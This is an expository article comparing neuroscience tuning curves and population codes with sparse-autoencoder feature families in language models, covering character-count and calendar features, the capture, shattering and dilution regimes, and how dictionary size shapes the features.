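# Tuning Curves and Sparse-Autoencoder Features: Where the Comparison Fails

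## Tuning curves, learned dictionaries and the comparison between them

A tuning curve, one of the oldest tools in sensory neuroscience, is a graph of a neuron's average response against some variable in the world, such as the tilt of an edge or an animal's position in a room. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a recent tool for studying artificial neural networks. An SAE is a small model that rewrites the long list of numbers a network computes at some stage as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope each will match something a person can recognise in the input.

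Some features form groups in which each feature covers part of the range of one variable. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, likened one such group, which tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text, to neurons that track an animal's location. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, drew a similar comparison for features that respond to calendar years. Neuroscientists have a good deal of theory about such groups of neurons. Whether it also applies to features depends on how the response curves of neurons and features arise.

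### How to measure a tuning curve

To measure a tuning curve, an experimenter picks a stimulus variable, shows an animal one value of it, and counts the spikes (brief electrical pulses) that a neuron fires. The count varies between showings, so the experimenter repeats the stimulus and averages the counts. Repeating this for other values gives a curve of average spike count against stimulus value.

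Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, fire most for edges of one orientation. *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes* measured this in mice by drifting striped patterns across a screen in 16 directions, in random order, for two seconds at a time. It repeated the patterns 8 to 12 times and fitted a smooth two-peaked curve to each neuron's responses in spikes per second. *Visual Cells Remember Earlier Applied Target*, a study of cats, used orientations 22.5° apart, with 25 trials for each.

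Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in one particular region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky first described such cells in the early 1970s from a subset of eight neurons in rats, according to *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*. Researchers let the rat wander and average the cell's firing over the rat's visits to each spot, rather than presenting the stimulus themselves.

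Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000), in a review of how populations of neurons carry information, write the response of neuron $i$ to a stimulus value $s$ as

$$r_i = f_i(s) + n_i, \qquad f_i(s) = k\,e^{-(s-s_i)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term, $f_i(s)$, is the tuning curve. In this common model it is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the neuron's preferred value $s_i$, with width $\sigma$ and height $k$. The second term, $n_i$, is noise, which takes a new value on every presentation. A neuron that averages 20 spikes per second for a stimulus moving at 90° might fire at 18 on one presentation and 22 on the next.

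"Noise" in this equation covers both truly random effects in the cell and anything the experimenter did not control. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists several things known to alter tuning, including stimulus contrast, what the animal saw just before, its movements and its brain state. So a tuning curve describes a neuron under the conditions of one experiment, and another experiment may give a somewhat different curve for the same cell.

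### Reading a variable out of a population

A neuron's firing rate is not enough to identify the stimulus, even when its tuning curve is known. A bell-shaped curve has the same height on both sides of its peak, so an orientation cell may respond equally to two edges rotated from its preferred orientation by the same angle in opposite directions (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). A second cell with a different preferred orientation can distinguish the two edges.

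A cricket senses wind direction with four neurons whose preferred directions are about 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, describe each tuning curve as a rectified cosine. The firing rate is a maximum of about 40 spikes per second times the cosine of the angle between the wind and the preferred direction, with negative values replaced by zero. If the 45° neuron fires at 20 spikes per second, the cosine is one half, so the wind is at either 105° or 345°. The 135° neuron would fire at about 35 spikes per second in the first case and be silent in the second, so the two rates together determine the direction.

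That sum used average rates, but an animal has only the noisy rates from a single trial. A rate of 54 might be 50 from the tuning curve and 4 from noise, or 30 and 24. This ambiguity shrinks with more neurons. Pouget and colleagues imagine recording from 64 motion-sensitive neurons with evenly spread preferred directions. Plotting each neuron's rate on one trial against its preferred direction gives a noisy hill whose centre lies near the true direction of movement.

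A representation of this kind, in which many units with overlapping tuning jointly carry a variable, is a population code. Any procedure that estimates the variable from the responses is a readout. (Neuroscientists usually say "decoder", but that word has another meaning in SAE research.) One simple readout, the population vector, scales an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction by the neuron's firing rate, adds up the arrows and takes the direction of the total. Another, maximum likelihood, picks the value of $s$ that makes the observed rates most probable, so it needs a model of the noise as well as the tuning curves. Readouts can be accurate even with few neurons. Pouget and colleagues estimate wind direction to within a few degrees from four noisy cricket cells, and, according to *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology*, recordings that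 cover only 40 to 50 place fields are enough to retrace a rat's path through a small space with high accuracy.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, its activations, for every word or piece of a word. Call one such vector $\mathbf{x}$, with $n$ entries. An SAE first computes an activation $z_i$ for each of its $m$ features:

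$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

$W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\mathbf{b}$ a vector of learned offsets. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The second half of the SAE, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

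Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, and $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant. Training adjusts all these quantities over a large body of text to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, where $S(\mathbf{z})$ might be the sum of all the activations and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only the $k$ largest activations to be non-zero. Bhalla and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. This matters because, if $S$ is the sum of activations and the lengths are free, training can halve every activation and double the length of every decoder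 direction, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The scale of an activation is therefore partly a convention, whereas a firing rate is measured in spikes per second.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), as in earlier work, the number of features, $m$, is far greater than the number of dimensions, $n$. The features therefore cannot all be linearly independent, and many different combinations of them could add up to the same vector. The penalty favours combinations with little activity.

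The analyst chooses the dictionary size $m$ and the sparsity setting ($\lambda$ or $k$) before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) worked with eight SAEs for a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. They concluded that the choice of size is subjective and advised researchers to try several and see which suits the task. A larger $\lambda$ makes activity sparser but reconstruction worse. The loss contains no term for any particular variable or for how many features should share it.

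### A small feature family

Some variables, such as the day of the week, are cyclic. In the simplest case, the variable is an angle $\theta$ and the network's activation vector is $\mathbf{x}(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. As $\theta$ goes from 0° to 360°, the vector moves once around a circle. This circle is the feature manifold, meaning the curve (or, with more variables, the surface) that activation vectors trace as a continuous variable changes.

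Now give an SAE four features with decoder directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, let each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, and set the offsets to zero. The activation of feature $i$ is then

$$z_i(\theta) = \max\big(0, \cos(\theta - \theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle of its decoder direction. At $\theta = 30°$ the activations are 0.87, 0.50, 0 and 0, and the decoder's sum is the point (0.87, 0.50), exactly where it should be. The same holds at every other angle.

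A feature's activation profile, the counterpart of a tuning curve, plots the feature's average activation against the variable over a chosen set of inputs. Here each angle has only one input, so the average is just that input's activation. In a language model, many passages can mention the same year or have the same number of characters on the line, and the profile averages over those the analyst chose for the dataset. A feature family is a group of features whose profiles cover different ranges of one variable. These four features form a family. Each is active over half the circle, and its range overlaps those of its two neighbours.

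These profiles are the cricket's tuning curves, shifted by 45° and with a maximum of 1 instead of 40 spikes per second. The decoder adds up the four directions, each weighted by its activation, which gives the population vector. In this example, reconstructing the activation vector and reading out the angle are therefore the same calculation. The weights were set by hand, so the example doesn't show what training produces.

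Trained SAEs do something similar on the same circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features that learned to reconstruct the circle's points, with each feature active on one arc. Covering a manifold with features that each respond to one region is called tiling. SAEs with more features could slightly lower their loss by tiling the circle with features that were active more rarely. The experimenters chose the number of features, whereas the cricket's four neurons exist whether or not anyone studies them.

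Neural manifolds and feature manifolds also lie in different kinds of space. For the neural version, Kriegeskorte and Wei treat each neuron's response as one coordinate, so the population's response moves along a curve as the stimulus changes, and the neurons' tuning curves determine its shape. A feature manifold lies in the network's own activation space and was there before anyone trained an SAE, so an SAE that represents a circle with four features and one that uses 24 are describing the same circle.

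### The argument from the likeness

The comparison invites an inference that is seldom spelled out. Reconstructed in steps, it runs:

1. Feature families have overlapping, localized activation profiles.
2. Neural populations that code a continuous variable have overlapping, localized tuning curves.
3. Results about reading a variable out of such neural populations follow from that shared property.
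4. So those results apply to feature families.

Premise 1 is empirical, and the evidence for it is good for several variables. Premise 2 is textbook neuroscience, at least as a first approximation. The dispute is over premise 3. Overlap and localization are properties of averages, and many of the best-known results use more than averages.

Analyses of tuning curves take the neurons as given. An experimenter may choose which neurons to record, but not how many the animal has or how broadly they respond. These analyses also make specific assumptions about noise. Maximum likelihood needs the probability of a whole pattern of rates, and Pouget and colleagues note that this is a product of one factor per neuron if the noise in each is independent of the noise in the others. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely a population pins down a value, likewise adds up neuron by neuron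 only under independent noise. Firing rates also cannot be negative. The usual model reflects these constraints by assuming that spike counts are uncorrelated between neurons and follow a Poisson distribution, which allows no negative counts and has a variance equal to its mean. *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* still uses this model for place cells, giving every cell a single bell-shaped field, the same maximum rate and Poisson spikes.

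Feature families fit some of these assumptions better than others. Their number depends on a setting. Running the same text through the same network twice gives every feature the same activation, apart from rounding, so the assumption of independent trial-to-trial noise doesn't apply. A ReLU keeps an SAE's activations non-negative, but an analyst can build a dictionary without that restriction.

A result about tuning curves may still hold for features that don't meet one of its assumptions, but it then needs a different proof. The population vector on the circle, for example, needs only the average curves, so it works without any assumption about noise. Pouget and colleagues give the rule of thumb, with a warning about correlated noise, that more cells generally make a readout more accurate because they can provide more information. This reasoning does not carry over to SAE features, because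 an SAE computes every feature from the same vector $\mathbf{x}$, and extra features cannot supply information about the variable that $\mathbf{x}$ lacks. On the circle, four features already recover the angle exactly, so another twenty would not improve the readout.

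## Evidence that feature families respond like tuned neurons

Feature families have an early precedent in image classifiers. Curve detectors are units that each respond most to a curved edge at one orientation, and several with different preferred orientations can cover a full turn, as orientation cells do in visual cortex. In 2024, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 and studied the curve detectors among the features (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*). Gurnee and colleagues group curve detectors with place cells and with the features they found in a language model. In all three cases, they write, separate units together represent a continuous variable, and each unit is active for a particular range of values.

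### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed maximum line width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to track how many characters the line already holds. Its input doesn't include this count, because the model receives tokens (words or pieces of words) without their lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, using line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line of a passage, the model was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability.

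To find features that track the character count, the researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is like an SAE, except that its features are shared across several layers of the network. For every feature, they computed an activation profile, which is the average activation at each character count. They then picked ten features whose profiles were smooth and varied strongly with the count.

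The smooth profiles are unsurprising, since the researchers selected for smoothness. How the ten profiles fit together is more informative. They cover the line in sequence, and for most character counts two of them are active, one rising as the other falls. In one example, a feature was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so a token at character 50 would activate both. Later features cover wider ranges than earlier ones, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to how animals represent numbers. Crosscoders of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges.

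The ten features also capture most of the network's average activation at each count. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activation vectors from these features alone, averaged them at each count, and compared the results with the true averages. The two curves nearly matched, apart from slight kinks near the decoder directions. Ten features were enough to approximate 150 positions because the relative strength of two neighbouring features indicates where the count lies between them.

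### The curve behind the features

The true averages form a feature manifold. Gurnee and colleagues computed the mean activation vector at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 means, which traced a twisting curve within those directions. Individual tokens also differ in meaning, grammar and much else, but averaging removes most of that variation.

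A linear probe, which estimates the count as a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, reached an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. A straight line is therefore enough for prediction, but Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the network might still use a curve, which needs more dimensions. Along a single line, 150 positions must either sit very close together or stretch out to very long vectors, while a curve can keep them apart at similar lengths. A curve also allows the network to rotate one set of positions against another, which it does when it compares the current count with the line width.

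The researchers then tested whether the network uses this curve. One of their prompts had an implied limit of 50 characters and stopped after 42, just before the word "aluminum", which would not fit. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The experiment replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c.$$

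Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation vector on the last token and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is the mean vector for count $c$. The researchers made the change at three neighbouring early layers and shifted the second-to-last token's count to match. Changing only the part of the vector inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the predicted line break. In a separate test, they set that part to zero, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

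Neural recordings rarely come with an intervention this precise, so in one respect the evidence for the network is better than the evidence for many tuned cells. But the intervention acted on the subspace rather than the ten features, so it shows that the network uses a representation of the count, which the features describe, without showing that the network divides the count into ten parts.

Some units with overlapping profiles are part of the network itself. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and Gurnee and colleagues found several that compare the current character count with the line width. Each head's output depends on how many characters remain and peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. A single head would produce similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Combining several heads with different peaks resolves this ambiguity, just as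 combining orientation cells does. The features that these heads activate resemble boundary cells, which are neurons that fire at a certain distance from a wall.

Gurnee and colleagues concede that "the analogies are not perfect", and say that some aspects of the representation come from constraints particular to language models. One such aspect is a pattern in the decoder directions that they call ringing. Neighbouring features have similar directions, more distant features point partly away from each other, and features still further apart have similar directions again. The researchers show that ringing arises when many vectors have to share a few dimensions, and credit Gorton with observing similar ripples in curve-detector features. Overlapping decoder directions have no counterpart in the usual picture of a neural population, where every neuron has its own coordinate.

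### Years with many peaks

Results from one model on an unusual task like counting characters may not generalise. Bhalla and colleagues studied more familiar variables in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained five types of SAE at layer 19 (standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), which differ mainly in how they limit or organise the active features. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and for the main analysis the researchers kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

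For calendar years, the researchers ran 199 prompts built from one short template through the model and plotted the ten most relevant features of each SAE. The features' profiles were smooth, localized and overlapping, but many had more than one peak. Most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit of the year, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

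A feature that responds to 1943, 1953 and 1963 cannot identify the year on its own, and neither can one that responds throughout the 1960s, but together they identify 1963. So the years still have something like a population code, but not all of its features fit a bell-shaped tuning curve with one preferred value $s_i$. Among neurons, the last-digit features are probably most similar to grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced places, rather than to place cells.

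For days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the circle of days, passed each point through an SAE and coloured it by the feature with the highest activation. The space divided into regions that matched the days, though their shapes depended on the type of SAE. This map shows which feature is strongest at each point, but not how that feature's activation changes with the day.

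Both datasets hold the context nearly constant. The year prompts all use the same sentence, and the 420 day prompts differ only in the day and the time. Experimenters who measure tuning curves similarly show an animal striped patterns on a plain screen. The year profiles cover responses within only one sentence, so the same features might respond differently to a year in the middle of a novel.

Bhalla and colleagues also checked that these curves affect the model's output. When they gradually moved the activation vector from the centre of the Wednesday prompts to the centre of the Thursday prompts, the model's answer probabilities changed smoothly. As with the character counts, the intervention moved the vector along the manifold rather than changing individual features.

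### Capture, shattering and dilution

Localized profiles are only one way for an SAE to represent a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features represents the whole manifold. The group has about as many features as the manifold's surrounding space has dimensions, and the same features are active at every point.
- **Shattering:** the manifold is split among many features, each active on its own small patch, with little overlap.
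- **Dilution:** several features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of features is much larger than capture would need.

The circle from the introductory example makes the difference concrete. (The calculation that follows is a derivation from the definitions, not a result in the paper.) The circle lies in a plane, so capture needs two features. Let their decoder directions be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, set the decoder's constant to $(-1,-1)$, and let the activations be

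$$z_1 = 1 + \cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 1 + \sin\theta.$$

Together, the two features then reconstruct the circle exactly, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Both activations are non-negative, and each is zero at only one angle, so neither feature is localized in any useful sense.

The four-feature family reconstructs the same circle just as well with less activity. Its activations sum to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, over the circle, compared with an average total of 2 for the two broad features above. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of activations, training should favor the four localized features. In this example, localized profiles follow from the penalty, although the loss has no term for a population code.

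To tell the regimes apart in practice, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on or off and fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that neuroscientists have also used to describe which neurons fire together. The model assigns each pair of features $a$ and $b$ a coupling $J_{ab}$. It is positive if the two tend to be active together once the influence of the other features has been accounted for, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For a group $G$ of features, the average sign of the couplings is

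$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

A value of $\rho$ near $+1$ in a small group indicates capture, and a value near $-1$ in a large group indicates shattering. If a large group has mixed signs, which bring $\rho$ closer to zero, it is in dilution.

In a test on synthetic data, the regime depended on how many features the analyst allowed to be active at once. The researchers placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 features on mixtures of them. They varied the limit on active features from 3 to 25. The SAEs shattered the manifolds at the lowest limits, came closest to capturing them at about 4, and diluted them at high limits.

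The SAEs trained on Llama showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues selected features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, and reconstructed each manifold from the selected features. Under capture, the reconstruction should stop improving once the number of features matches the number of dimensions. On average across manifolds and SAE types, it kept improving well past that point. The couplings within groups also had mixed signs, which counts against shattering.

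Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, illustrates the result with temperature in a plainer account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A feature labelled as being about cold weather is active at one end of the temperature manifold, and one labelled as being about extreme heat is active at the other. The features in between cover regions that differ in size and position.

Dilution makes features harder to interpret individually, but it only slightly weakens the comparison with neurons. Bhalla and colleagues liken shattering to place cells, which become active in turn as an animal moves. Many neural populations overlap more than that. In the earlier example of 64 motion-sensitive neurons, many cells respond to each direction. The irregular widths and mixed responses of diluted features are a bigger departure from the standard model than this overlap is, because the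 model gives every neuron the same curve, shifted to a different preferred value.

### Repeating the counting experiment

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot inspect its activations. They can only check for the same structure in models whose weights are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) did this using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and SAEs that other groups had already trained.

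Some features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had hill-shaped profiles. One Llama feature peaked near character 62 and one Gemma feature near character 69, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features in each model were spread over almost the whole line. GPT-2, an older model, had less clean profiles, with more of them concentrated at the edges of the range. It was also poor at the task, with models in the GPT-2 family predicting between 12% and 20% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B.

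Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide a second check in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B and found the strongest count signal at the same layer as T-Tech did. They analyzed the curve rather than SAE features. Removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased the model's line-break error, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

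| Study | Model | Layer with the best probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 (only value given) | 0.985 | 95% in six directions |
| T-Tech | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% in three |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.86 | 96.8% in three |
| T-Tech | Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% in three |
| T-Tech | GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% in three |

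Unlike in Haiku, the count signal in the open models is strongest in later layers, never in the first two. In every open model except GPT-2, three directions account for about as much of the variance as six do in Haiku. The two Llama probes give somewhat different results, perhaps because Todd and colleagues left out counts below 20.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the models and how much from the text, because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths and T-Tech used only one. With a single width, the number of characters so far nearly determines the number remaining. A feature that peaks 62 characters into a 150-character line also peaks about 88 characters before the limit, and T-Tech's data cannot show which count it tracks.

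T-Tech's check on the SAE features was also weaker than Gurnee and colleagues' check on Haiku. T-Tech projected the mean vectors onto the space spanned by the chosen decoder directions, and in Llama and Gemma the projected curve nearly overlapped the original. This shows that this space contains the curve. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual activations, which is closer to what a population code requires.

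Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on line breaking, which cut its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 and slightly sharpened the curve. When they copied the position along the fine-tuned curve into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The removal test showed that the original model depends on its count representation, but improving the count alone hardly improved its line breaks.

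### Where the profiles are less orderly

The same geometry appears in some related tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports it in a larger Llama model that had to write sentences of a fixed length. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so their result is more an extension of the original finding than an independent check.

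Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tried to extend it to other ordered variables, with more mixed results. They examined how SAE features in two Gemma models respond to the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row of a table and the order of magnitude of a number. For each variable, they ranked features by how much their average activation varied and counted how many of the top 20 peaked at more than three times their mean.

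In the smaller model, 15 of the top 20 bracket features passed this test at the best layer. At an earlier layer, where more than two-thirds of the top features passed, Bassi and Tomar found one feature that responded sharply to depth zero, one that rose steadily with depth and one that peaked at the greatest depth. They describe this as clean tiling. Some caution seems warranted, because they also found that the mean vectors for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and that probes identified the depth of new tokens only a little over half the time.

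For indentation and table rows, features mostly distinguished zero from other values and carried little information about finer position. In Haiku, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found families of features specialised for particular table rows and columns. Responses to number magnitude were the least orderly. Up to 12 of the top 20 features had a strong peak, but their profiles were erratic and did not form an ordered family. A strong peak is therefore a poor test on its own, because a set of sharply selective features need not cover a variable usefully.

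Premise 1, that feature families have overlapping, localized profiles, is well supported for character counts and years, less directly supported for days, and unsupported for number magnitude in the Gemma models. Premise 3, that results about neural readouts depend only on this shared property, has not been tested. The reconstruction from ten features in Haiku compared averages, and the probes, which missed the count by about 5 characters, used the full activation vector rather than the features. A direct test would estimate the count from the features' activations on single tokens and compare the errors with those predicted by tuning-curve theory.

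## How dictionary size sets the number and width of the features

Gurnee and colleagues picked ten character-count features from a dictionary of 10 million. A dictionary of 20 million might contain the same ten, or twenty that are each half as wide. In the second case, the number and width of the features would partly reflect the dictionary size that the analyst chose.

### What can change when a dictionary grows

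In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three for the same text. One responded most strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode readable text. This replacement of one feature by several more specific ones is called feature splitting.

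Some splits match distinctions that the network itself makes. A small dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary had one feature for "the" in machine learning, which did the same for "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which did so for "quotient" and "subgroup". Features could also merge from one size to the next, so the splits did not form a simple tree.

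Splitting is a change between two dictionaries, while tiling is the way one dictionary's features cover a manifold. If a larger dictionary covers the same manifold in smaller regions, its features have split. But the base64 features split without tiling a manifold, because letters, digits and encoded text are not ranges of one continuous variable.

A larger dictionary can also replace general features with combinations of them, which is called composition. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular decoder directions of length one, and each has an activation of 1. Their activations add up to 2, while a single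 feature of length one pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for "blue square", even though that feature adds no information.

SAEs can learn combinations of features even without a larger dictionary. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs on a toy network with two sets of two features. The four features had four possible combinations, but the SAEs mostly learned the combinations, across a wide range of learning rates and penalties. Many still did so when three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature.

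*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less tidy change called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some inputs because more specific features have taken over its role there. In an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, one feature responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction included a small component for the initial S. Without that component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on how the model spelled the word.

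"A is for Absorption" reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE learned a single feature for the pair, and its feature for the more general one didn't fire when both were present. As with "blue square", one SAE feature then fires instead of two. Among Gemma-2-2B SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, absorption was more common in the larger and sparser ones.

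Judging from their definitions, these changes should affect activation profiles differently. Splitting along a variable narrows the profiles. Composition with a second variable can lower a feature's average activation without changing its range. Absorption can leave a gap in a profile. For example, a feature for the 1940s might not activate for 1945 if that year has its own feature.

Theories differ on whether a general feature that has split returns in a larger dictionary. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives that an optimal dictionary has no feature that turns on only while another is active. Intact features for "starts with S" and "short" would break this rule. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that the general feature will reappear in a still larger dictionary if the sparsity is set appropriately. The theories may disagree because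 they define sparsity differently. Dorrell's loss penalises every unit of activation, while the other theory limits how many features can describe an input, which may leave room for both a general feature and a specific one.

### More features on the same circle

The circle from the introduction shows why profiles narrow even when the network stays the same. (The calculations here are derivations, not published results.) Place $N$ features at equal intervals around the circle, with decoder directions of length one, and allow only non-negative activations. Neighbouring directions are then $\delta = 2\pi/N$ apart. A point at angle $\varphi$ past one direction can be rebuilt exactly from that feature and the next:

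$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\delta - \varphi)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}.$$

Each feature is active from its left neighbour's direction to its right neighbour's, a range of $4\pi/N$. Its activation peaks at 1 whatever the value of $N$. The two activations add up to

$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\varphi - \delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}, \qquad \text{with mean} \quad \frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}.$$

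In any exact code, the activations sum to at least 1, because they scale vectors of length one that must add up to a point at distance 1 from the origin. With more features, the mean sum gets closer to 1.

| Features on the circle | Range of each feature | Mean sum of activations | Mean squared error with one active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.055 | 0.050 |
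| 24 | 30° | 1.006 | 0.006 |

If the loss penalises the sum of activations, 24 narrow features therefore have a lower loss than four broad ones, although both reconstruct the circle perfectly. The gain from adding features shrinks quickly, because each doubling of $N$ removes roughly three-quarters of the sum's remaining excess over 1.

The last column covers a different kind of sparsity, in which only one feature may be active at a time. Each feature then covers half the range shown in the table, and adding features reduces the reconstruction error rather than the penalty. Under both kinds of sparsity, having more and narrower features lowers the loss.

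### What a one-layer encoder can achieve

This ideal code picks the best activations for every point separately. A standard SAE can't do this, because it computes all its activations with one layer of weights and a ReLU. As Dorrell points out, this restricts what the SAE can learn. If every feature on the circle uses the same settings, its activation has the form

$$z_i(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; a\cos(\theta - \theta_i) - b\big).$$

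With four features, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ give the ideal code exactly. With eight, $a = 1/2$ and $b = 0$ also reconstruct the circle perfectly, but each feature is still active over 180° and the mean sum is still 1.273.

Narrower ranges need a positive $b$, which makes the reconstruction inexact. If each of the eight features covers 90° and peaks at 1, points halfway between two neighbouring features are reconstructed 1.37 from the centre instead of 1. Widening the ranges to 135° and rescaling the activations keeps every reconstructed point within about 5% of the circle, and the activations then sum to about 1.15 on average. An encoder can therefore benefit from more features, but its features are broader and it reduces the sum less than the ideal code does.

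This fits the results for SAEs trained on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, where extra features covered shorter arcs but lowered the loss only slightly. The loss levelled off only after the circle had dozens of features. With a penalty weight of 0.1, moving from four features to 24 would lower the loss by less than 0.03, even under the ideal code.

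### Competition for features

A dictionary for a real network also has to represent everything else in the activations. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as an allocation problem. They treated activations as sums of components, some of them discrete and others manifolds. If component $i$ occurs in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $N_i$ features, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(N_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i N_i = m.$$

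Here $L_i(N_i)$ is the loss on that component and $m$ is the dictionary size. A discrete component needs only one feature, so if all components were discrete, a dictionary of $m$ features would represent the $m$ most common ones. On a manifold, extra features can keep lowering the loss, so tiling a common manifold more finely may reduce the total loss more than representing a rarer component.

To see when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assumed that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each component to $N_i^{-\beta}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that components become rare more quickly, and a small $\beta$ means that extra features lower the loss slowly but for a long time. In the best allocation, one more feature would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went, which gives

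$$N_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

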